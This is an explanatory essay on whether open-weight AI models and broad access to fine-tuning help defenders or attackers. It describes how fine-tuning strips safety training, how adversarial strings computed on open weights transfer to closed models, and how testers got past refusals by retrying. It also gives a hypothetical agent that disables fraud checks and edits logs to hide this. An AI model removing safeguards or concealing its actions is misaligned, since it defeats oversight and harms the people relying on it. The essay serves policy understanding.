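# Does broad access to training AI models help defenders against misaligned or malicious systems?

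## What broad access means, and who the defenders are

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Some open-weight models are now only months behind the most capable systems, and people who work on AI safety and computer security disagree about whether this helps defenders. Some hold that the best protection against dangerous AI is to let many people study and retrain capable models, because more people then look for flaws and fewer depend on a handful of companies for their security. Others answer that publishing a model helps attackers faster than it helps defenders, and that nobody can undo it. The dispute covers both AI that people use to do harm and AI that pursues aims nobody meant it to have.

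### Weights, fine-tuning and safety training

The language models behind products such as ChatGPT are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is stored as a number called a weight, and a large model can have a trillion weights. The weights start out more or less random, and training adjusts them little by little until the network's output is useful. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file, some standard software and enough computer memory can run the model.

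Developers train a model in stages. In the first, pre-training, the model predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text, and after each error an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, says this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result of pre-training is a base model, which has learned a great deal about language, code and science but has no consistent way of responding to requests.

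Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiology images, or a security firm on records of past break-ins. The developer can give the model good answers to imitate, or let it make attempts and reward the ones that turn out well, which is called reinforcement learning. As in pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, but fine-tuning needs far less data, computing power and money. Bengio and colleagues cite a reported cost of about $10,000 for fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model.

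Because of that difference in cost, hardly anyone can pre-train a leading model, but many more people can fine-tune one. In practice, then, broad access to training mostly means the freedom to fine-tune published weights. The largest open-weight models still take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, guidelines from the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, so an outsider should not expect to match DeepSeek's costs.

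Safety training is mostly fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline harmful requests and behave as its developer intends. In the main method, people rate the model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Developers also collect prompts that have tricked a model into misbehaving and train it to handle them properly. These methods are only partly effective. Human ratings are a rough measure of good behaviour, and Bengio and colleagues report that attackers keep finding new prompts that get through.

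Safety training changes the same weights that hold everything else a model can do, so a developer who releases those weights cannot lock it as a separate component. Anyone able to fine-tune the model can change the weights again, and some people undo safety training by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety while customising it, and standard tests often failed to flag the damage.

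The wider term is safeguards, which covers everything meant to limit misuse. Besides safety training, developers filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. They also use filters to block harmful requests and answers while the model is running, monitor how customers use it, and close the accounts of people who abuse it. Safety training and data filtering shape the weights themselves, so anyone who copies the weights copies their effects too, while the other safeguards apply only when the model runs on the developer's servers.

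### From hosted access to open development

Developers can give outsiders different levels of access to a model. Hosted access lets people use the model on its developer's servers, through an app or their own software. Hosted fine-tuning also lets them train a version of it there. Publishing the weights gives them the model itself, and open development adds the data, code and methods used to produce it.

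| Form of access | What a user can inspect | What a user can change | What the developer can still monitor or withdraw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hosted access | The model's answers | The instructions and documents that go in | All use of the model; can refuse requests, ban accounts or retire the model |
| Hosted fine-tuning | The answers, before and after training | Behaviour, by supplying training examples | The same, plus the training examples and every fine-tuned version |
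| Downloadable weights | Every weight, and the computation inside the model as it runs | Anything in the weights, including the effects of safety training | Nothing that happens on other people's machines; only licence terms remain |
| Full open development | The weights, the training data and the code, often with logs and half-trained versions | The training process itself, for anyone with enough computing power | Likewise only licence terms, where there are any |

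Hosted fine-tuning seems to be a compromise between control and freedom, but it has proved unreliable for users. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues gave GPT-5 as their example of a model that customers could fine-tune through its developer's interface. In May, OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it. In July, it extended the closure to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and after 6 January 2027 the remaining customers will be unable to start new training jobs. Models they have already fine-tuned will work only until OpenAI retires the base model. OpenAI will retire GPT-5, along with its fine-tuned versions, on 11 December 2026, after six months' notice. A security team that had built a tool on one of those versions would have to start again on another model.

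Hosting also doesn't guarantee that safeguards hold. Tse and colleagues note that customers can override a hosted model's safety training through a fine-tuning interface. The developer can at least notice this, since the training examples and all later use pass through its servers.

Some companies host fine-tuning for models whose weights are already public. Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, sells such a service, called Tinker. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati introduces Tinker*, the company aims it at researchers and developers who want to train open-weight models without managing the machines. In July 2026 the company released its own model, Inkling. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that customers could fine-tune Inkling on Tinker and that anyone could download its full weights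 from Hugging Face, the central public repository for AI models. Hosting of this kind saves the user trouble but gives the developer little control, because a customer who dislikes the service's terms can take the weights elsewhere.

Publishing weights cannot be undone. Hugging Face can delete its copy of a model, which Bengio and colleagues think is a real obstacle to casual misusers, but other people keep the copies they have downloaded. A developer who discovers a flaw can issue a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. The developer's remaining means of control is the licence. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by a researcher who builds such models, sorts licences into permissive ones, which let people use, modify and sell the model more or less freely, and custom ones, which attach conditions. The Chinese model Kimi K3 requires a separate agreement from companies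 that sell access to it and pass $20 million in revenue; GLM-5.3, from Z.AI, requires a security review of companies above $10 billion. Other licences ban particular uses. Courts have tested few of these terms, and Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. Such terms probably bind a company with lawyers and a reputation, but it is hard to see them stopping a criminal.

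Most developers of downloadable models release too little for the models to count as open source, although people often call them that. In science and software, open source means that outsiders can see how something was made. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition and found that none included the account of the training data that the definition asks for. Without the training data and code, outsiders can study what a model does, and even how its internal computation produces an answer, but they can only guess which part of its training caused that behavior.

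A few developers do publish the rest. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, released the *Olmo 3* family of models in November 2025 with the material from every stage of their making, so that users could trace the models' behaviour back to their training data. A year later it published Olmicro, a set of five small models with versions saved throughout training, so that researchers can watch an ability appear, or go back to an earlier point and train differently from there. Ai2 says outside researchers have used its open releases to uncover unintended behaviours and gaps in medical knowledge. The largest Olmicro model has 2.7 billion weights, a small fraction of what the leading models have, so outsiders can examine the least capable models most fully.

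In late 2026 the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. They are months behind the best closed models, which outsiders can use only through hosted access. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, first among open-weight models on 3 December, about three months behind the leading closed model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

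### Defenders and attackers

Defenders include people with quite different jobs. Software maintainers, many of them volunteers, need to find and fix flaws in the programs that everyone else relies on before somebody exploits them. Company security teams mostly use software that others wrote. They install the fixes, monitor their networks and respond to break-ins, often while handling data that they are not allowed to send to an outside firm. Safety researchers study AI models to find out when and why they misbehave. Model hosts, meaning repositories such as Hugging Face and companies that run open-weight models for paying customers, can take down a dangerous version or cut off a customer. States test models through bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and hold classified threat intelligence that private companies lack.

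These groups do not all need the same access, so a policy that serves one well can serve another badly. A maintainer looking for a flaw wants the most capable model available and may not need its weights. A security team may want an open-weight model simply because it can run on the team's own machines, which keeps confidential files in-house and prevents a supplier from switching the model off during an incident. A researcher who studies a model's internal computation often cannot work without the weights, but an older or smaller model may be enough.

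Attackers vary at least as much. They range from well-resourced groups, such as state hacking units and the larger criminal organisations, which have their own engineers, money and computers, to opportunists who use whatever tools are available. Tse and colleagues divide the people who might use or modify an open-weight model more finely, by what they can do to it. Ordinary users leave the weights unchanged and rely on tricks that others have published. Skilled developers can fine-tune the model on a single machine with LoRA, a technique that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build software around it that lets it act autonomously. The best-equipped actors have resources comparable to the developer's.

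People in one tier can use what people in another have made. An opportunist doesn't need to know how to remove safety training if a professional team has already done it and posted the modified model for download. Tse and colleagues therefore advise developers to judge a release by what the most capable group could do with it, and to assume that everyone else may receive a copy. The largest models are a partial exception, since the opportunist would still need the hardware to run them.

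Nothing in a model identifies a request as defensive. Attackers and defenders both ask models to find flaws in software, and a state may employ people to find them for both attack and defense.

### Malicious and misaligned systems

A malicious system is an AI system that a person uses, or has altered, to do harm. For example, a thief might download an open-weight model, fine-tune it to stop refusing harmful requests, and have it write messages that trick bank customers into giving up their passwords. That model does what its user wants, whereas a misaligned system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. For example, a company might ask an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, to make its payment software faster. Even though nobody has tampered with it, the agent might switch off the fraud checks to gain speed, then edit the logs so that the engineers do not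 notice.

The two cases call for different defences. Refusals and account bans hinder the thief, but publishing the weights removes the bans and makes the refusals easy to strip out. Neither defence does much against the agent, because the user is honest and the request was reasonable. The company needs some way to check the agent's work, look inside the model, or retrain it once the behaviour comes to light, and access to the weights could help with the last two. Some cases fall in between. For example, someone can train a backdoor into a model, which is behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, and then publish the weights. The model would look misaligned to a company that downloaded it in good faith, although a person planned the behaviour.

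Much of the writing on open weights covers only malicious use. Tse and colleagues leave out loss of control, the extreme outcome in which AI systems operate beyond anyone's control, because they say no substantial evidence shows that open-weight release makes it worse than closed release does. They intend to add it if such evidence appears.

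## The case that broad access strengthens defenders

The idea that distributing AI widely is itself a protection against misuse goes back to the founding of OpenAI in December 2015. OpenAI began as a non-profit research laboratory co-chaired by Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Its founders wrote on its website that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", according to MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015).

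In an interview with Musk and Altman, quoted in *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015), the journalist Steven Levy asked whether a "Dr. Evil" could use OpenAI's work too. Altman replied that people are already protected against villains because most people are good and together they contain the rest. He expected "many, many AIs" to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He was more afraid of a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it. The only reason Altman gave for thinking the good users would win was that they would outnumber the bad ones.

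Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, made a fuller argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023). He was responding to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for developers of the most capable models. Howard points out that such models are general-purpose tools, like computers or pens, and nobody can guarantee that a tool of this kind will never do harm. A regulator who insists on a guarantee therefore pushes developers to keep the model to themselves and offer the public a narrow service. People with the full model then have a large advantage over everyone else, because they can study its weights, fine-tune it and use it to build better models.

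Anyone who cares about money or power will want that advantage, and Howard thinks many of them will get it. In 2023 he estimated that training a leading model cost about $100 million, which a large company or most governments could afford. Others could use bribery, blackmail or theft. Training costs have risen since, but large companies and most governments can still afford them. The restriction would then leave the best models with those who could afford to train them or were willing to steal them, while the law-abiding public had only the service. Howard would rather regulate how people use AI. He favours liability for harm, safety checks before anyone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and better protection for dangerous equipment such as machines that print DNA.

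In July 2024, when Meta was publishing the weights of its Llama models, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* that if everyone has similar models, governments and other institutions with a lot of computing power can keep bad actors who have less in check. For instance, a bank could run a model over its own systems day and night, while a gang could afford to run one for only a few hours. A year later, Zuckerberg said Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks of superintelligence, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*.

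Both companies now keep their main models closed. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) notes that Meta launched Muse Spark in 2026 without downloadable weights, and that OpenAI has published some open-weight models but not its flagships. The reason may be commercial rather than safety. In the paper's model of the market, a developer opens up fully when keeping its customers would cost too much, and holds back when openness would make it easier for them to switch to a rival.

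### The argument in 2026

Security researcher Joshua Saxe argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that broad access to AI favours working defenders. He points out that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more of the chips that run AI, and control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before releasing it. In his view, defenders also have more to gain from AI, because skilled, well-funded attackers can already break into almost any organisation by traditional methods. Defenders are losing, which gives them a strong incentive to adopt new tools quickly. As support, he notes that AI able to help with scams and impersonation has been available for years and has not transformed crime.

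The policy Saxe draws from this is mostly about hosted access. He wants companies to make their best security capabilities widely available in closed models, with monitoring and quick action against abuse. He thinks attackers will avoid monitored services and use open-weight models with the safety training removed, so defenders would have the better tools. He also wants more American open-weight models, but for a different reason. He accepts that they would give attackers more unmonitored capability, but he thinks it is more dangerous for servers across the democracies to run commands issued by models that China controls.

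In an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Brian Williamson, a consultant whose clients have included technology companies, governments and regulators, asks policymakers to assume that sophisticated attackers will eventually have capable models whatever the rules. Restriction may delay them, but it may also leave defenders without comparable tools. Safeguards can have the same effect, because the early steps of attacking a network and defending it look alike, so a model that refuses to help with one will often refuse to help with the other. Williamson gives the example of Hugging Face, which turned to a Chinese open-weight model after commercial ones refused to help it investigate an intrusion in July 2026.

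The industry began campaigning on this argument that month. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had just released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled the best American ones, and Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open models. On 24 July, companies and other organisations published an open letter against prohibiting open weights. The original version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and the security company CrowdStrike. Microsoft coordinated the letter, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*. By 3 August, Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon.

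Most of the letter concerns the economy: cheaper AI, more competition and customers who do not depend on a single supplier. The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", among them modified versions that are hard to trace. They answer that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable capability to detect and simulate attacks. They add that closed models can fail or be hacked without outsiders knowing, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The signatories do not explain why defenders need to download a comparable model when they might use one on its developer's servers.

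Many of the signatories would profit from what they recommend. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) says that how a company makes money can help predict its position. Nvidia sells the chips that models run on, so it gains from every additional model in use. Three days after the letter, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose members call open models "defensive assets, not liabilities". Replit builds products on other companies' models, and its president told Forlini that he would welcome the pressure Chinese models put on prices. OpenAI's signature is harder to explain this way, because the company mostly sells closed models and cheap open ones could cut its margins. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may fear officials deciding which models companies can offer.

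Anthropic did not sign. It sells closed models, so it too has a commercial interest in the outcome. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a ban on open weights but rejects the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more.

### The argument step by step

No single advocate makes the whole case. Combined, and put as strongly as they would want, it runs as follows:

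1. Most people who would use capable AI want to create things or protect them, and only a few want to do harm.
2. The most dangerous of those few will get capable models anyway, by training them, stealing them or downloading them from a country that allows their release.
3. Restrictions therefore fall mainly on people who obey them, and those people include nearly all defenders.
4. When both sides have similar models, defenders can do more with them, because they have more people and computing power and control the systems under attack.
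5. Outsiders who can inspect and retrain a model will find flaws and develop safeguards that its developer would miss.
6. If a few companies hold the best models, a single theft or failure can endanger everyone, and nobody else is strong enough to resist a holder who abuses that position.

Therefore, society is safer when capable models, including their weights, are widely available than when a few companies keep them.

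The argument that broad access strengthens defenders rests on three claims that advocates often treat as one: broad access lets more people find flaws, it lets defenders match attackers' tools, and it keeps any single holder of AI from becoming too powerful. Any of these could be true while the others were false, and they require different kinds of access.

### More people find flaws

Advocates usually support this claim by citing open-source software. As Howard points out, nearly every website now depends on programs that anyone can read and change, such as the Linux operating system. In the 1980s, many people had expected software to advance only if companies kept tight control of their code. Computer security specialists also distrust "security through obscurity", which means relying on secrecy to keep a system safe, because the protection fails once the secret is out. Howard adds that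 OpenAI and Anthropic justify building powerful models partly by saying that studying the risks properly requires access to the best models. If that reason is good, it also applies to independent researchers.

Open-weight models resemble open-source software less than the letter implies. A programmer can find a faulty line in source code and submit a correction for the next version, but nobody can read a trillion weights that way. Researchers have to test the model's behaviour or use special methods to work out how it works internally, usually without the training data that would show where a fault came from. Repairing a fault usually means more training, and they cannot be sure that this has not changed something else.

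Even with ordinary software, publishing the code helps only if somebody examines it. The Heartbleed bug went unreported for two years in OpenSSL, an open-source program that much of the web used for encryption.

The word "flaws" also covers both bugs in ordinary software and faults in the model itself, such as a backdoor. A hosted model may be able to find the software bugs, so faults in the model are a better reason to ask for the weights. Publishing the weights makes people safer only if enough outsiders have the skill and hardware to study the model and can learn things from the weights that they could not learn by querying it. Repairs must also reach users before attackers exploit the flaws they find, since attackers can download and study the same weights.

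### Defenders match attackers' tools

Much depends on whether attackers already have the capability or soon will. If so, keeping it from defenders reduces safety and gains almost nothing. But if attackers would have had to wait years without the release, the release itself created the threat that defenders now have to counter. Williamson's assumption that sophisticated attackers will eventually have capable models doesn't settle this, because "eventually" could mean next month or the end of the decade. It also leaves out less sophisticated attackers, who may depend entirely on what others publish.

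Defenders must also be able to make better use of the same model than attackers do. Saxe and Zuckerberg describe advantages that defenders have as a group, but not every defender has them. Microsoft has far more computing power than any criminal gang, but a hospital with old software and two technicians may not, and the gang can choose to attack the hospital. The large defenders' resources therefore have to reach the weak ones, perhaps through companies that use AI to find and fix bugs in widely used software. Saxe lists the weaknesses that let attackers into most networks, including administrators' login pages exposed to the internet, accounts protected only by a password, and software with known flaws that nobody has updated. A better model can help find these weaknesses, but somebody still has to fix them.

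Defenders don't need downloadable weights for any of this if a developer lets them use its best model for security work and keeps it available. But the developer may not control whether the model stays available. Forlini writes that in June 2026 the Trump administration effectively forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market over security concerns.

### No single holder becomes too powerful

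Altman's main worry in 2015, and Howard's in 2023, was concentrated power more than computer security. Someone who shares that worry could accept that open weights will lead to more break-ins and still prefer open weights to having one company or government control the most important technology. Hosted access does little to address the worry, because the company that runs the service can withdraw access.

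Open weights help only if they stay close to the best private models and if having them brings real power. The second condition is complicated by computing power, since an organisation that can run a thousand times as many copies has a large advantage over another with the same weights. Zuckerberg's argument relies on that inequality, because it lets large institutions check small criminals. This is less reassuring to anyone who fears the large institutions themselves. An advocate can reply that there would be many of them, in different countries, and that they would check one another. That seems reasonable, but a balance among perhaps a few dozen governments and companies falls short of making AI an extension of every individual's will.

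The case for broad access also depends on how fast AI improves. Alexander granted that OpenAI's plan made most sense if AI improved gradually and people could control it, but thought the danger of monopoly would then be modest. Microsoft once dominated personal computing with Windows, and Apple and Google still overtook it. He feared that if AI instead went from animal-like to superhuman ability within weeks, everyone's AIs would have no time to balance one another, and the most careless developer could use the published research to build the first dangerous system. Neither scenario has fully matched events since. AI has improved quickly, but the best open-weight models are only months behind the best publicly available closed ones, which is closer to what Altman hoped for than to what Alexander feared. Altman also assumed that people would be able to control their AIs, while Alexander thought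 there was a good chance that they would not.

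## The case that it strengthens attackers more

Alexander replied to OpenAI in the month it was founded that Musk and Altman were worrying about who would get to use a superhuman AI when they should have been worrying about whether anyone could control it. He doubted that its makers could make it do what they meant, and joked that if a Dr. Evil really had the first superintelligence under control, people should celebrate.

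Alexander pictured AI development as a race between a Dr. Good, who tests a system for as long as it takes to be confident in it, and a Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. Skipping the tests is faster, so Dr. Amoral wins if the two start even. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would see the danger and join Dr. Good, giving the careful side enough of a lead to have time for testing. But if Dr. Good's team publishes its work as it goes, it has no lead, because Dr. Amoral can download the work and switch the system on while the tests are still running.

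Alexander compared OpenAI to imaginary people in the 1920s who fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. They design a version that anyone can build from car parts and send the instructions to every household, although a mistake in assembly would destroy a hemisphere. A monopoly would have been bad, but not nearly as bad as this. He thought a monopoly on AI would also be the lesser danger, because a government could break up or regulate a company that grew too powerful, but nobody could undo the loss of control over a superhuman system.

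In an email that Willison (2024) quotes, Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, agreed that if AI improved very suddenly and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He expected OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to its goal, but he favoured sharing in the meantime, partly because it helped with recruitment.

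Hibbard (2016) also cited the need for hardware in an early objection to Alexander. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard expected the first human-level AI to require large-scale computing resources. So far, that looks right for leading models, and it means a careless amateur could not build one from research papers. Published weights remove much of this protection, because the developer has already paid for the training.

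The philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out the argument about races more carefully in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He thought almost any increase in openness was desirable in the near term, but he worried about the last stretch before superintelligence. If every laboratory has the same algorithms, the leaders will be close together, and one that slows down will lose its place. Yet a laboratory may need to slow down for safety. In Bostrom's examples, some safety work might be possible only once the rest of the system exists and then take six months, or the safe version might run a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. A laboratory that is years ahead can accept either setback and stay ahead, but one whose rivals are weeks behind probably cannot. The more rivals it has, the more likely one of them is to go ahead without the safety work.

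Bostrom also asks what happens if some technology makes attack inherently easier than defence. His example is a microorganism that is cheap to engineer and prohibitively expensive to guard against. The chance that somebody releases it, through accident, war or blackmail, rises with the number of independent groups able to make it. This is a serious problem for Altman's reply about Dr. Evil, which relies on good users outnumbering bad ones, because a single user could do the damage however many good users there are.

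He also saw benefits in openness. Outsiders may be less prone than a developer to wishful thinking about the safety of the developer's system, and more willing to work on a problem whose solution benefits everyone. He therefore wanted laboratories to share their safety methods and let outsiders help with safety research, where they could do so without giving away too much else. He thought late openness would probably increase the risk, but he called his conclusions tentative, and they concern source code and scientific ideas more than finished models. His argument about close races applies only in part to model weights, because a rival cannot learn from them how to build the next system.

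Not everyone worried about AI safety agreed with him. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) reported disagreement within the field and said the fear of concentrating power over AI's values was justified.

### Why AI is not like open-source software

By 2023 the argument had moved from superintelligence to models that might be a generation away, and from careless developers to malicious users. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) thought openness had done far more good than harm until then. But they expected some upcoming models to be capable of serious harm, such as helping people make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and thought developers should not publish those models, "at least not initially".

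Advocates of openness had pointed to software, where publishing code often helps defenders more. Seger and colleagues answered with a framework from two other researchers, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, which sets out five things to ask before publishing anything that both attackers and defenders could use:

- Would either side have got hold of it anyway?
- How well can each side understand and apply it?
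- How many more people will work on defences once it is public?
- Do effective fixes exist?
- How hard is it to get those fixes to everyone who needs them?

In ordinary software, attackers could often have found a flaw without its publication, a patch usually removes it completely, and automatic updates deliver the patch. Flaws in AI models are harder to fix, because they are hard to locate and retraining often reduces bad behaviour without eliminating it.

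Users also have less reason to install a safety update than a software patch. A patch protects the person who installs it, but a safety update may remove something that person wants. Seger and colleagues give the example of an image generator that can produce nude art. An artist might keep the old version to preserve that ability, and a criminal has strong reason to keep it too.

Publishing one model's weights can help attackers bypass the safeguards of other models. Seger and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to calculate strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. The same method worked against GPT-4, Bard and Claude, whose weights were private.

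They, too, called their conclusion tentative, because the balance would differ between models and uses. They were more confident of the narrower claim that openness favours attackers more in AI than in software. That could be true even if openness helped defenders on balance.

### Why a mistaken release lasts

Suppose a developer publishes a model and learns a month later that it is very good at breaking into hospital networks. According to *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), removing the public download can slow the model's spread, but attackers can keep their copies and ignore any corrected version. The developer cannot see who they are, so it cannot cut them off.

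A model's own refusals will not delay attackers for long. In 2025, AISI wrote that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes were enough to undo existing methods for making safety training resist tampering. CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, says that people who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however robust.

A developer that makes the opposite mistake, keeping a harmless model on its own servers, can still publish the weights later. Waiting therefore preserves a choice that release removes, and that choice matters most when the developer is unsure whether the model is dangerous. Developers usually are unsure. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that a system is dangerous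 but not that it is safe.

Suppose the developer thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that publishing would do more harm than good, and six months of study would settle the question. Waiting then has a nine-in-ten chance of losing six months of benefits and a one-in-ten chance of preventing the harm. By this rough calculation, waiting is better if the harm would be more than nine times as large as six months of benefits. Someone who thinks the model could help start a pandemic will easily conclude that the harm is that large, but someone who expects only a few more scam emails may not.

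This treats the lost six months as a temporary setback, but some of the losses would be permanent. If criminals steal patient records through a flaw that the hospital's security team could have found first with the model, publishing the weights a week later does not undo the theft. Bostrom makes a related point about AI that could greatly extend lives: almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so even a modest delay matters a great deal to people alive now. Restrictions can also be hard to lift, because a company or government with sole possession of a powerful model benefits from them. It may use the time to entrench itself and never publish the weights.

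The harm from a release also doesn't necessarily last as long as the weights. A two-year-old hacking model will still be on people's hard drives after defenders have fixed most of the flaws it can find. Knowledge of how to make a dangerous virus does not go out of date in the same way, because people remain vulnerable until somebody develops and distributes a vaccine. The irreversibility argument is therefore stronger for biology than for cybersecurity.

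How much defenders lose by waiting also depends on what they can use in the meantime. Those with hosted access to the same model lose only what the weights would have added, while those with nothing to use may lose a great deal. The delay may achieve very little if another developer publishes an equally capable model during the six months.

### The premises and the conclusion

Taken together, these writers supply the following argument:

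1. Some AI models will be able to help people do harm on a very large scale.
2. For some kinds of harm, one or two users are enough, however many others mean well.
3. Anyone with a model's weights can remove its safeguards, fine-tune it for harmful work and use it unobserved.
4. Many attackers could not train or steal such a model, so they would have to wait for somebody to publish one.
5. Defenders can get most of what they need through hosted access, and they need time to turn what they find into fixes that reach everyone.
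6. Nobody can recall published weights, while a developer that has withheld them can publish them later.
7. Developers cannot yet show before release that a highly capable model is safe.

Therefore, developers should withhold the weights of their most capable models until they have good evidence that society's defences can cope.

The argument does not apply to most models, because they are too weak to do serious damage. Its weakest claims are that attackers would have to wait and that hosted access gives defenders most of what they need.

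### Who holds this view now

The best-known critics of the pro-openness argument do not want to ban open weights. On 27 July 2026, three days after the open letter, Amodei wrote in a statement for Anthropic that the company had never advocated a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He most fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression, and he says this danger is the same whether or not the government publishes the weights.

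Open weights are more relevant to his second fear, that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems. He thinks open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones in this respect, because nobody can withdraw them and their use is hard to monitor. But he sees no point in forbidding American businesses to use them, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

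He would instead require safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He also wants tighter controls on advanced chips and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). In August, Fortune (2026) reported that he favoured rules that would "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks. Compulsory tests could still prevent some open releases. If testers fine-tune a model first, as an attacker would, they may find that it is safe enough to host but too dangerous to publish.

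Amodei's main example of an advantage for attackers comes from biology. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Defending against it would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. The open letter published by Nvidia does not mention biology, and its argument about matching attackers' tools concerns cybersecurity.

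AISI sees both benefits and risks in open-weight models. In 2025 it called them the "lifeblood" of open research. In July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it listed privacy and control as advantages and said that some of its own safety research needs access to weights. But it also wrote that publishing a model with dangerous capabilities creates a "persistent and irreversible" risk of misuse. When it tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, on hacking tasks, the model occasionally refused, but the testers got past the refusals by trying again.

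AISI found that the best open-weight models it tested were as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI treats this gap as time for defenders to prepare, so a shorter gap leaves them less time. It does not conclude that open weights help attackers more overall.

Some people who value openness want restraint to protect it. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, fear that one major misuse could turn the public against open models. They propose stricter conditions for more capable models, and perhaps releasing some weights only to verified users. Elizabeth Seger, the lead author of the 2023 paper, also sees a strong case for openness. Her clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns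 Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026).

### Which attackers?

"Attackers" is a vague term to base a release decision on, and developers have done little to make it more precise. In a master's project at Tsinghua University, posted online in August 2026, Zhang examined the safety policies of twelve developers to see which attackers they were worried about. Some wrote only of "low skilled" or "well-resourced" actors. The start-up Magic was more specific, describing a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million to spend on computing. Nvidia's policy did not describe the attackers. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had largely disclosed nothing of the kind, although they have the least control over their models after release.

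Zhang proposes that developers describe each possible attacker by six attributes before they test a model: technical skill with AI, knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, equipment, money and time. A small group of extremists, for example, might have little money or equipment but know a lot of chemistry and be willing to spend months on a plan. Published weights could help such a group more than they would help a state weapons programme, which has its own experts and laboratories. A test that paired the model with a novice for an hour would not detect how much it could help the group.

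The scheme makes disagreements easier to see but does not resolve them. Zhang argues that open-weight models favour attackers, citing early polling of experts that suggests offence has an advantage, at least in the short term. The project did not measure what any of these attackers could do with a model.

### Who profits from restriction

Companies that sell closed models stand to gain from limits on free competitors. Shortly before the open letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, saw a danger of regulatory capture, in which rules meant to protect the public instead protect the largest companies. The worry is reasonable because a company with billions in revenue can pay for safety tests more easily than a new one can. Amodei's proposal would exempt less capable models, but a start-up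 that caught up with the leaders would still have to pay for the tests.

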